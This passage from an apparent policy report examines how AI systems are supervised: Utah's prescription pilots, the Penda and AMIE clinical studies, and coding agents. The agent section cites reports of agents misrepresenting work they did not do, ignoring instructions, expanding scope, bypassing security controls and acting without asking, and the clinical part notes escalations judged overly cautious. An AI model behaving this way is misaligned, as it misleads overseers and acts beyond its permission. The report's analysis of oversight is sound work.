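2. The system checks Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

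Suppose a man photographs a bottle of 10 mg blood-pressure tablets, but the network shows that his doctor raised the dose to 20 mg last month. Because the doses differ, the case goes to a physician. If the doses match but he has begun to feel faint when he stands up, the system will detect the faintness only if its questions cover it and he answers accurately. A physician who reviews the conversation will have only the same information.

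Access to the man's medical record might help. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing records. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its Medical Licensing Board, lists improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

The agreement lists 192 drugs or combinations that the system may renew. They include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. They also include levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and spironolactone, for heart failure, both of which normally require periodic blood tests. The list therefore does not match the report in Medical Economics (2026) that the pilot excluded higher-risk drugs and those that require regular laboratory monitoring. The state has since removed flecainide,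 which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that an AI system approved the renewal, can send the renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians. The system must also escalate a case by itself if it finds conflicting information or a possible complication, or if the case is too complex. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not define them. These criteria are much vaguer than the STRETCH criteria for nurses, such as a CD4 count under 50, and rely more on the system's judgement.

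### Liability for a bad renewal

Patients keep their ordinary right to sue. The state requires companies in the prescribing pilots either to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription.

The state also says in its published answers that the licensing standards for those physicians "are untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the system, if the physician has no direct contact with the patient and acts only as the named prescriber. An injured patient could still sue, but the physician would have less reason to fear discipline for a decision made in their name that they had never checked.

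Nolla's agreement has a stronger rule for the company itself. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause. Nolla also had to submit those terms to the state before launch.

### Doctronic's stages and first results

Under the original agreement, physicians would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. They would then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact, and 5–10% of renewals each month from then on. The state later tightened the first stage by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions separately. The office must also approve the move to the second stage, whereas the clinics in STRETCH decided for themselves when their nurses were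 ready.

The change matters because safety with common drugs is weak evidence of safety with dangerous ones. If only 10 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners and all 10 had been correct, the true error rate for blood thinners could still have been as high as 26%. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the last group moves to the next stage.

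Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians were still approving every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the other cases, the reviewing physician asked for more information, which a second physician thought was unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

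The higher figure is biased upward. According to Fierce Healthcare, second physicians saw only the cases that the first had declined to approve. Their opinions could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because nobody checked the first physician's approvals for mistakes. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the system had collected. According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, which is encouraging despite these limits.

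Physicians also judged 31% of the system's clinical escalations to be overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That could reduce physicians' workload, but it might also remove escalations that patients needed. The state says its agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But the company has to pay for the physicians who receive the escalated cases, so it seems to have a financial reason to escalate less.

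About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and has since started an independent evaluation.

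Doctronic's agreement names measures for judging each stage, such as how often its system agrees with physicians, but sets no pass mark. Legion Health, another company in the programme, has one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short. Even with a pass mark, some weaker systems can get through by luck. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test.

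### Doctors' objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. That is a reasonable defence of the first stage, but it does not cover the later stages, in which renewals take effect without a physician's approval. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

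The American College of Physicians objects to those later stages. It argues that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or needs an examination, and that agreement with physicians does not by itself establish that a system is safe to work independently. Both points are sound, but physicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic's proposal notes. A fair test would compare the problems the system misses with those physicians miss in ordinary practice, which agreement rates don't measure.

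The evidence before the pilot was also thin. Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and it did not cover prescription renewals. According to TechRepublic, an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026 found that Utah had put meaningful safeguards in place, but criticised the limited evidence before deployment and the unresolved questions of accountability.

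### Nolla's first prescriptions

Nolla's system treats adults with acne that is not severe. It examines photographs of the face and structured answers about the patient, then picks from a set of approved treatments. It can offer only treatments applied to the skin (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

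The list of treatments limits the harm the system can do, but the system can still misdiagnose a patient. It might mistake rosacea, another skin condition that causes red bumps, for acne. This error would usually be reversible, since the patient could stop using the cream. Acne is therefore a sensible place to begin, even though diagnosing a new patient is harder than renewing a prescription.

Across its prescribing pilots, Utah requires a system to hand over a case if the condition is getting worse, the patient's identity or record does not match, or any safety concern arises. These rules can't help when the system confidently mistakes another disease for acne, because nothing triggers a handover.

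For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, they review prescriptions daily, after the system issues them. After that, they review a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which could also mean 500 more after the first 100. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. At that rate, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some of those disagreements might reflect a preference between two suitable creams, so the state needs to count serious errors separately.

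Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules. The system may also count as a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority, which leaves open whether Nolla needs that approval.

### What an error-free record can show

If physicians review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no serious error, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is still about 3%. If the system makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n*. After 500 cases with no serious error, the bound is about 0.6%.

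This calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 60%, they see errors at a rate of 0.6*p*, and the bound becomes 3/(0.6*n*), or 5% after 100 cases. The reviewers in Ethiopia who relied on health workers' records found only 31% of the missed referrals.

| Cases with no serious error found | Bound if reviewers catch all errors | If they catch 60% | If they catch 31% |
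|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 5% | 9.7% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage, for one group) | 1.2% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.3% |

If reviewers find one error, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Each bound is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the review record, and the actual rate may be far lower. Whether a bound is low enough depends on the harm an error would cause. An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable when the error is an unsuitable acne cream that the patient can stop using, but for a blood thinner it would mean six serious errors in every 1,000 renewals.

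The formula also assumes that cases are independent and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. Doctronic's founders say that many patients return quickly for a second or third renewal. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients with two each, and the system always got both of a patient's prescriptions right or both wrong, the record would contain only 125 independent cases and the bound would be 2.4% instead of 1.2%.

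The patients may change too. Early users of an acne app may be young and comfortable with technology, while later ones may have darker or older skin that the system assesses less accurately. Suppose the system always misdiagnoses a condition that affects 1% of patients. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 patients has the condition, in which case the system will misdiagnose every later patient who has it until someone notices.

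### Weekly samples

Once physicians review only a sample, they may take time to notice a problem. If 1% of decisions are wrong and physicians check 50 a week, the chance that a week's sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over four weeks it rises to 87%. If physicians catch only 60% of the errors they review, the chance that they catch at least one is 26% in a week and 70% over four weeks.

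In Doctronic's third stage, if 10 of 1,000 monthly renewals were wrong, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. Even when a sample includes an error, physicians correct only that case unless they also search for others like it.

A random sample is still necessary to estimate the overall error rate fairly. But it makes sense to add a second sample of the cases where an error would do the most harm, such as renewals of blood thinners. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every interaction. This could find errors that a sample would miss, but a model similar to the prescribing system may miss that system's errors, so physicians should test it on known errors first.

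### What happens after an update

A record of safe prescribing applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Suppose Nolla's system completes 400 cases without a serious error, and the company installs a new model that completes another 100. Strictly, only the last 100 count, so the bound goes back to 3%. Combining all 500 would be justified only if the two versions were equally likely to make serious errors, which is what the company would be trying to find out.

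Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for training on patients' outcomes, but has no rule for restarting the count. If the company tunes the system to escalate less, the new version will approve cases that the old one sent to physicians. These may be harder than the cases the old version approved, so its record could be an especially poor guide to how well the new version handles them.

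Returning to full review after every small change would be expensive and might discourage companies from fixing known faults. A cheaper method is to run the new version on stored cases and have physicians examine every decision that changed. If 12 of 500 decisions differ, physicians have only those 12 to judge. But this method tests the system's decisions better than the questions it asks patients. If the new version no longer asks about fainting, the stored cases will still include patients' answers about it, and the test won't reveal the fault. Some new patients would therefore need full review after any change to how the system takes a history.

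### Britain's plan for staged approval

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on medical AI in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main proposal to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new AI model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in real use.

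The commission also wants regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use. Neil Lawrence, who chaired its technology group, argues that a single approval is not enough because generative AI can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after release. The commission recommends a public source of safety information about each device, including adverse incidents, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

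Britain would regulate the device, whereas Utah waives its rules on who may practise medicine. In principle, a national regulator could require the same evidence from every company. It could also combine reports from many hospitals, which would reveal rare errors much sooner than one company's sample of 50.

A system would move up a stage based on its real-world safety and performance, but the MHRA's announcement does not specify how many cases it would need or what error rate would be acceptable. The announcement also sets no threshold for moving a system back down, although the proposed monitoring and enforcement powers could support one. Utah can modify or end a pilot at any time, but this also leaves the decision to officials' judgement.

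A rule for moving down has to allow for chance. Suppose a regulator returned a system to full review whenever a weekly sample of 50 contained two or more serious errors. If the true error rate were 5%, this would happen in 72% of weeks, so the rule would usually catch a badly deteriorating system within two weeks. If the rate were 1%, it would happen in about 9% of weeks. The regulator would have to decide before monitoring began whether a 1% error rate is acceptable, because that determines whether 9% is too often or too seldom.

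Monitoring also requires staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed. The government has not committed to the plan. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promised a separate cross-government response on how the government would consider the recommendations and take them forward.

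## AI in supervised clinical consultations: a Nairobi clinic chain and Google's history-taking system

In Utah's prescribing pilots, physicians check an AI system's decisions. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult instead checks clinical officers' decisions while the patient is still at the clinic. The main danger is that a clinician ignores good advice. Google's guardrailed AMIE is closer to the Utah systems but has a narrower scope. It interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and a physician then decides what to tell the patient. Its main danger is that the physician approves bad advice.

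### Green, yellow and red alerts

Kenya's clinical officers train for three years and then do a one-year supervised internship. They provide much of the country's primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult. Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

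The second version, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe and test, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o model in the background. Each time an officer finishes part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the model reviews the record so far and returns a colour:

- Green means no concerns. The officer sees a tick and carries on.
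- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the officer can open the advice or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. The officer must open and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

Officers must acknowledge a red alert, but they do not have to follow it. For example, an officer who prescribes an antibiotic that the notes do not justify can keep the prescription after reading the warning. If the officer removes the antibiotic, the model checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green. Penda counts a visit as "left in red" if the last check of any part of the record was red.

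Penda had to decide how serious a problem should be before an alert interrupts the officer. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert, but Penda relaxed the standard for patients' histories because early tests produced too many pop-ups. Too many warnings cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to them. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert made the model check the next section before the officer had finished writing it, which could set off another inappropriate alert.

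### Errors before and after coaching

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 patient visits to 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The approximate error rates below are derived from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report for March and April, after Penda began coaching officers.

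| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction in first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

In the first month, officers with the tool left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as in the comparison group, where the model ran but officers never saw its alerts. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and started coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly feedback, and managers showed officers how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues' rates, much as supervisors did with the dashboard in Mali. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool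 and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

Besides coaching officers, Penda fixed delays that had caused some advice to arrive too late, and persuaded officers who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy to write them earlier. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of coaching from the effect of a faster tool. Coaching also did not work for everyone, since the officers who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end.

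Officers seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model rated at least one part of the record red on first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but hardly changed in the other group. Officers may have developed better habits, or learned to write notes that the model rates well.

The physicians who judged the errors saw only the records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters versus 490 by the end). A fuller note can make the same care look better. As in the Ethiopian study of sick children, a record can't show a symptom that the health worker overlooked. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% by the physicians' ratings and 21.5% by those of GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may have arisen because AI had also shaped the notes. Several of them worked for OpenAI, which funded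 the study.

### The effect on patients

In a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

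Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the comparison group.

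The result is compatible with a useful benefit or none. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller fall. They estimated that the tool's effect lay between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

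NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, emphasises a different result. An expert panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. This is encouraging, but better records do not necessarily mean better care, and the tool did not significantly change how officers used antibiotics or managed high blood pressure.

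Several factors may explain why patients' results did not clearly improve. Most problems in primary care get better anyway, and Penda already audited its officers' work. Some officers in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study. The trial added no incentives for officers to use the tool, and they fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. In the earlier study, officers typically spent 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, so acting on alerts may take time that officers did not spend during the trial.

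A trial of this size can also miss rare but important successes. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart murmur that she would have missed "on any other day", and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often this happens, but a safety check should produce correct referrals like this one.

### How guardrailed AMIE avoids giving advice

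AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that may not give individual medical advice. They define this as a diagnosis for a particular patient, or a recommendation of treatment, tests or other steps tailored to that patient. A consultation works as follows:

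1. AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it keeps to itself, and asks more questions to choose between them.
2. Before each reply goes to the patient, a separate AI component checks it for individual advice. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times.
3. AMIE summarises what it has learned and invites corrections and questions.
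4. It drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
5. A physician reads the drafts beside the full transcript and edits them, then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

This is still prior review, but the physician can do it hours later, so no one has to watch the conversation.

The checking component matched human labels on 96% of replies in earlier conversations, which averaged 13 replies each. If its errors were independent, it would misclassify at least one reply in about 41% of conversations (1 − 0.96¹³). But some errors would be false alarms, and AMIE's instructions already prohibit giving advice, so far fewer conversations would contain a violation. The labels were also uncertain, because the three medical students who classified the replies agreed on only 80% of them.

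Inviting patients to correct the summary can reveal information that the questions missed. In one test, an actor playing a woman with a stomach ulcer mentioned only at that point that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding. AMIE had not asked about this, so if she had not volunteered it, the physician would not have seen it in the note or the transcript.

### Scoring the simulated consultations

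Vedadi and colleagues chose 60 medical conditions, and a laboratory for simulated clinical exams wrote a scenario for each, with a correct diagnosis, suitable next steps and a list of warning signs to ask about. British guidance expects physician associates to manage half of these conditions, and the other half are beyond that level. Actors played each patient three times, once with AMIE, once with a doctor who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kinds of drafts. More experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who wrote them, and independent physicians scored the results.

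| Measure | AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs, covering 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% in the two human groups.

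These results are good evidence that AMIE can do this job in a simulation, but weak evidence that it is better than clinicians at their normal work. The doctors had to use text chat and withhold the advice they normally give, and they had no training for the task. Gemini, the Google model that AMIE runs on, also graded the diagnoses. Independent physicians preferred AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses too, so the choice of grader probably does not explain the whole gap.

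Raters found that AMIE definitely broke the rule against giving individual advice in none of its 60 consultations, compared with 15% of the doctors' consultations and 5% of the other clinicians'. With only 60 consultations, however, AMIE's true rate of definite violations could be as high as about 5%. Raters also did not clear AMIE of violations in six consultations. In one, it was unclear whether AMIE broke the rule by suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one person judged each conversation, so some violations may have gone unnoticed.

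### What the reviewing physicians changed

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 60% of the time that physicians in an earlier study had needed for a full text consultation. Reviewers did not send the message for 7% of patients. If all of these patients needed a full consultation, the average physician time per patient would rise to 67% of a full consultation. One physician could therefore handle about one and a half times as many patients, a useful but modest gain for a system that does the whole interview and writes the first draft. AMIE's notes also took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE's were longer.

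The reviewers saw a possible or definite clinical reason to change 45% of AMIE's draft messages to patients. Some of their edits corrected invented details or told the patient to seek more urgent care. The edits about urgency matter because all three groups often failed to recommend urgent care when the scenario required it, and rarely recommended it unnecessarily.

Yet the edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Independent physicians thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43% of scenarios. Part of the decline may be due to chance, because a very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers were also new to the task and told the researchers that editing was mentally demanding. Besides sending a message or requesting a follow-up, they wanted options such as phoning the patient or calling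 an ambulance.

Approval by a qualified person therefore does not by itself show that review adds safety. A clinic that uses such a system should compare drafts before and after review, and count how often reviewers fix dangerous errors and how often they introduce them.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice. This version interviewed patients up to five days before an appointment and, unlike the guardrailed version, told them about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

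The watching physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. They stepped in with comments three times, to check for an emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct a date. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 56%. Blinded physicians found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value.

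The practice had excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. Two patients who should have been excluded still got through because the reason on their appointment record did not match what they wanted to discuss. This emerged during the chat. An exclusion list can fail this way when it relies on information recorded before the interview.

The study had no comparison group, and patients needed a computer and good English. The researchers switched to a faster, slightly weaker model after 50 chats, so neither model was tested in 100. A physician watched each chat, so the arrangement saved no staff time. The study is reasonable evidence that a supervised trial is feasible, but not that AMIE would be safe if a physician only reviewed the chats afterward.

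### Alert fatigue, unread drafts and wrong advice

A typical officer in the first Penda study had 395 visits in 11 weeks, so if 35–45% began with a red alert, that officer would have seen one in roughly 140 to 180 visits. Some officers complained of too many prompts, or of repeated red alerts for decisions they had already justified, such as giving an injection to a patient who could not keep medicine down. The left-in-red rate still fell over the whole period, so alert fatigue did not outweigh the effects of coaching and a faster tool. Seven weeks of coaching is too short to show whether that would last.

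AMIE gives the physician a long note to read for every patient, though it does not interrupt anyone. Physicians in the simulation had to open each case and make a decision. Clinicians in Boston did not have to read the summary, and in 16 of 60 surveys (27%) they reported that they had not had a chance to look at it or the transcript. They still saw the patient themselves, so an unread summary did little harm, but if the physician's review were the only check, an unread draft would go straight to the patient.

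At Penda, acting too little on AI advice was a much more common problem than automation bias, the tendency to trust such advice too much. The expert panel in the randomised trial judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. It judged officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if officers had wrongly followed all 42 bad alerts, these would account for only 6% of the unjustified decisions, so most of the rest must have been failures to act fully on sound advice.

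This does not show that officers can recognise bad advice, and the tool can also mislead them without showing a red alert. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours are therefore informative, but an officer who treats a green tick as approval will miss many errors. In one case, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

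Simulations are a poor way to measure automation bias. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's drafts knew they were in a study, and they saw errors often enough to stay alert. A physician who has approved 300 good drafts in a row, with a waiting room full of patients, may read the next one less carefully. Actors also follow a script, so they can't show how often real patients forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or ignore the final message.

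None of these studies deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice to see whether they would accept it. A clinic could do so by adding drafts with known errors to the physician's queue and removing them before they reach a patient. If a physician caught 12 of 20 such errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. That range is wide, but the clinic could use the measured rate instead of a guess to correct the error rate it calculates from physicians' reviews.

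## AI agents in software and office work: approvals, interruptions and questions

A physician who reviews AMIE's drafts makes one decision per patient, while someone who supervises a coding agent may face a decision every few seconds. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and many of these steps can do damage. Companies that sell coding agents have detailed records of how people supervise them, but the records cover users' behavior much more than the harm that follows, so there is less evidence on outcomes than in the clinical trials.

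### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

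Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users let through.

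The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval before acting. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The increase in questions on complex tasks suggests that the agent can detect to some extent when a task is hard, though Anthropic concedes that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

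In the approximately 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. One instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts therefore have more to check per instruction, although they are also better placed to notice a mistake.

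### The failures that users report

For Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, the important failures are those in which an agent handles delegated work in a way the user did not expect. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts on the discussion site Reddit and found 6,623 reports of such failures, which they sorted into 23 kinds. These are some of them:

| Failure | What the agent does | Share of reports |
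|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reports work it did not do | 10.3% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
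| Over-escalation | Asks when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

Reddit users complained more than three times as often about agents not asking a question as about agents asking a needless one. People are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question, so this doesn't show that agents ask too little. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often Reddit users reported each failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

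Survey participants rated the severity of needless questions at 1.9 out of 5 on average, and bypassing a security control at 4.2. They generally expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. These are opinions about hypothetical cases, and only 14 to 17 people rated each failure. A Reddit post gives an example of a hidden failure, in which an agent reported that it had updated 15 files and the user later discovered that it had missed one. A supervisor who reads only the agent's report is in the same position as the Ethiopian reviewers who relied on health workers' records.

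As a long-term remedy, participants most often suggested changing the agent's instructions (36% of suggestions). This takes little effort, but one of the most common complaints is that agents ignore their instructions.

### When asking is worth the cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the person it asks catches the error, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. A question prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so asking pays when

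*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose an office agent is about to order £500 of printed brochures and is unsure which logo the client wants. Asking an employee costs £5 of their time. If the employee would certainly catch a mistake when asked, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. If the employee would catch only half of such mistakes, the threshold rises to 2%.

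The value of *d* can be far lower than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding project. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With *L* and *c* as in the brochure example, these rates would give the following thresholds:

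| Chance that the person catches the error | Ask if the chance of being wrong exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 5.9% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.4% |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 20% |

People may be more careful in their own projects than the testers, who had none of their own work at risk. But real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of its proposed plans, which suggests that they think more about a plan than about a single command. An employee who sees both logos side by side would probably do better than one who sees only a button marked "approve".

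An action can still be risky when the threshold is high. If the agent has a 5% chance of ordering the wrong brochures, the expected loss is £25. Asking an inattentive employee costs £5 and prevents only £3.40 of that loss. Asking the client's account manager might cost £15, but if the manager catches 90% of errors, the question prevents £22.50. When *d* is low, the company should look for a better check before letting the agent proceed unchecked.

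Each extra question can also make the next one less useful. At a 10% risk of error, a question early in the session would prevent £8.50 of expected loss, but after 50 requests it would prevent only £2.50, half the cost of asking it.

### When the agent misjudges its own risk

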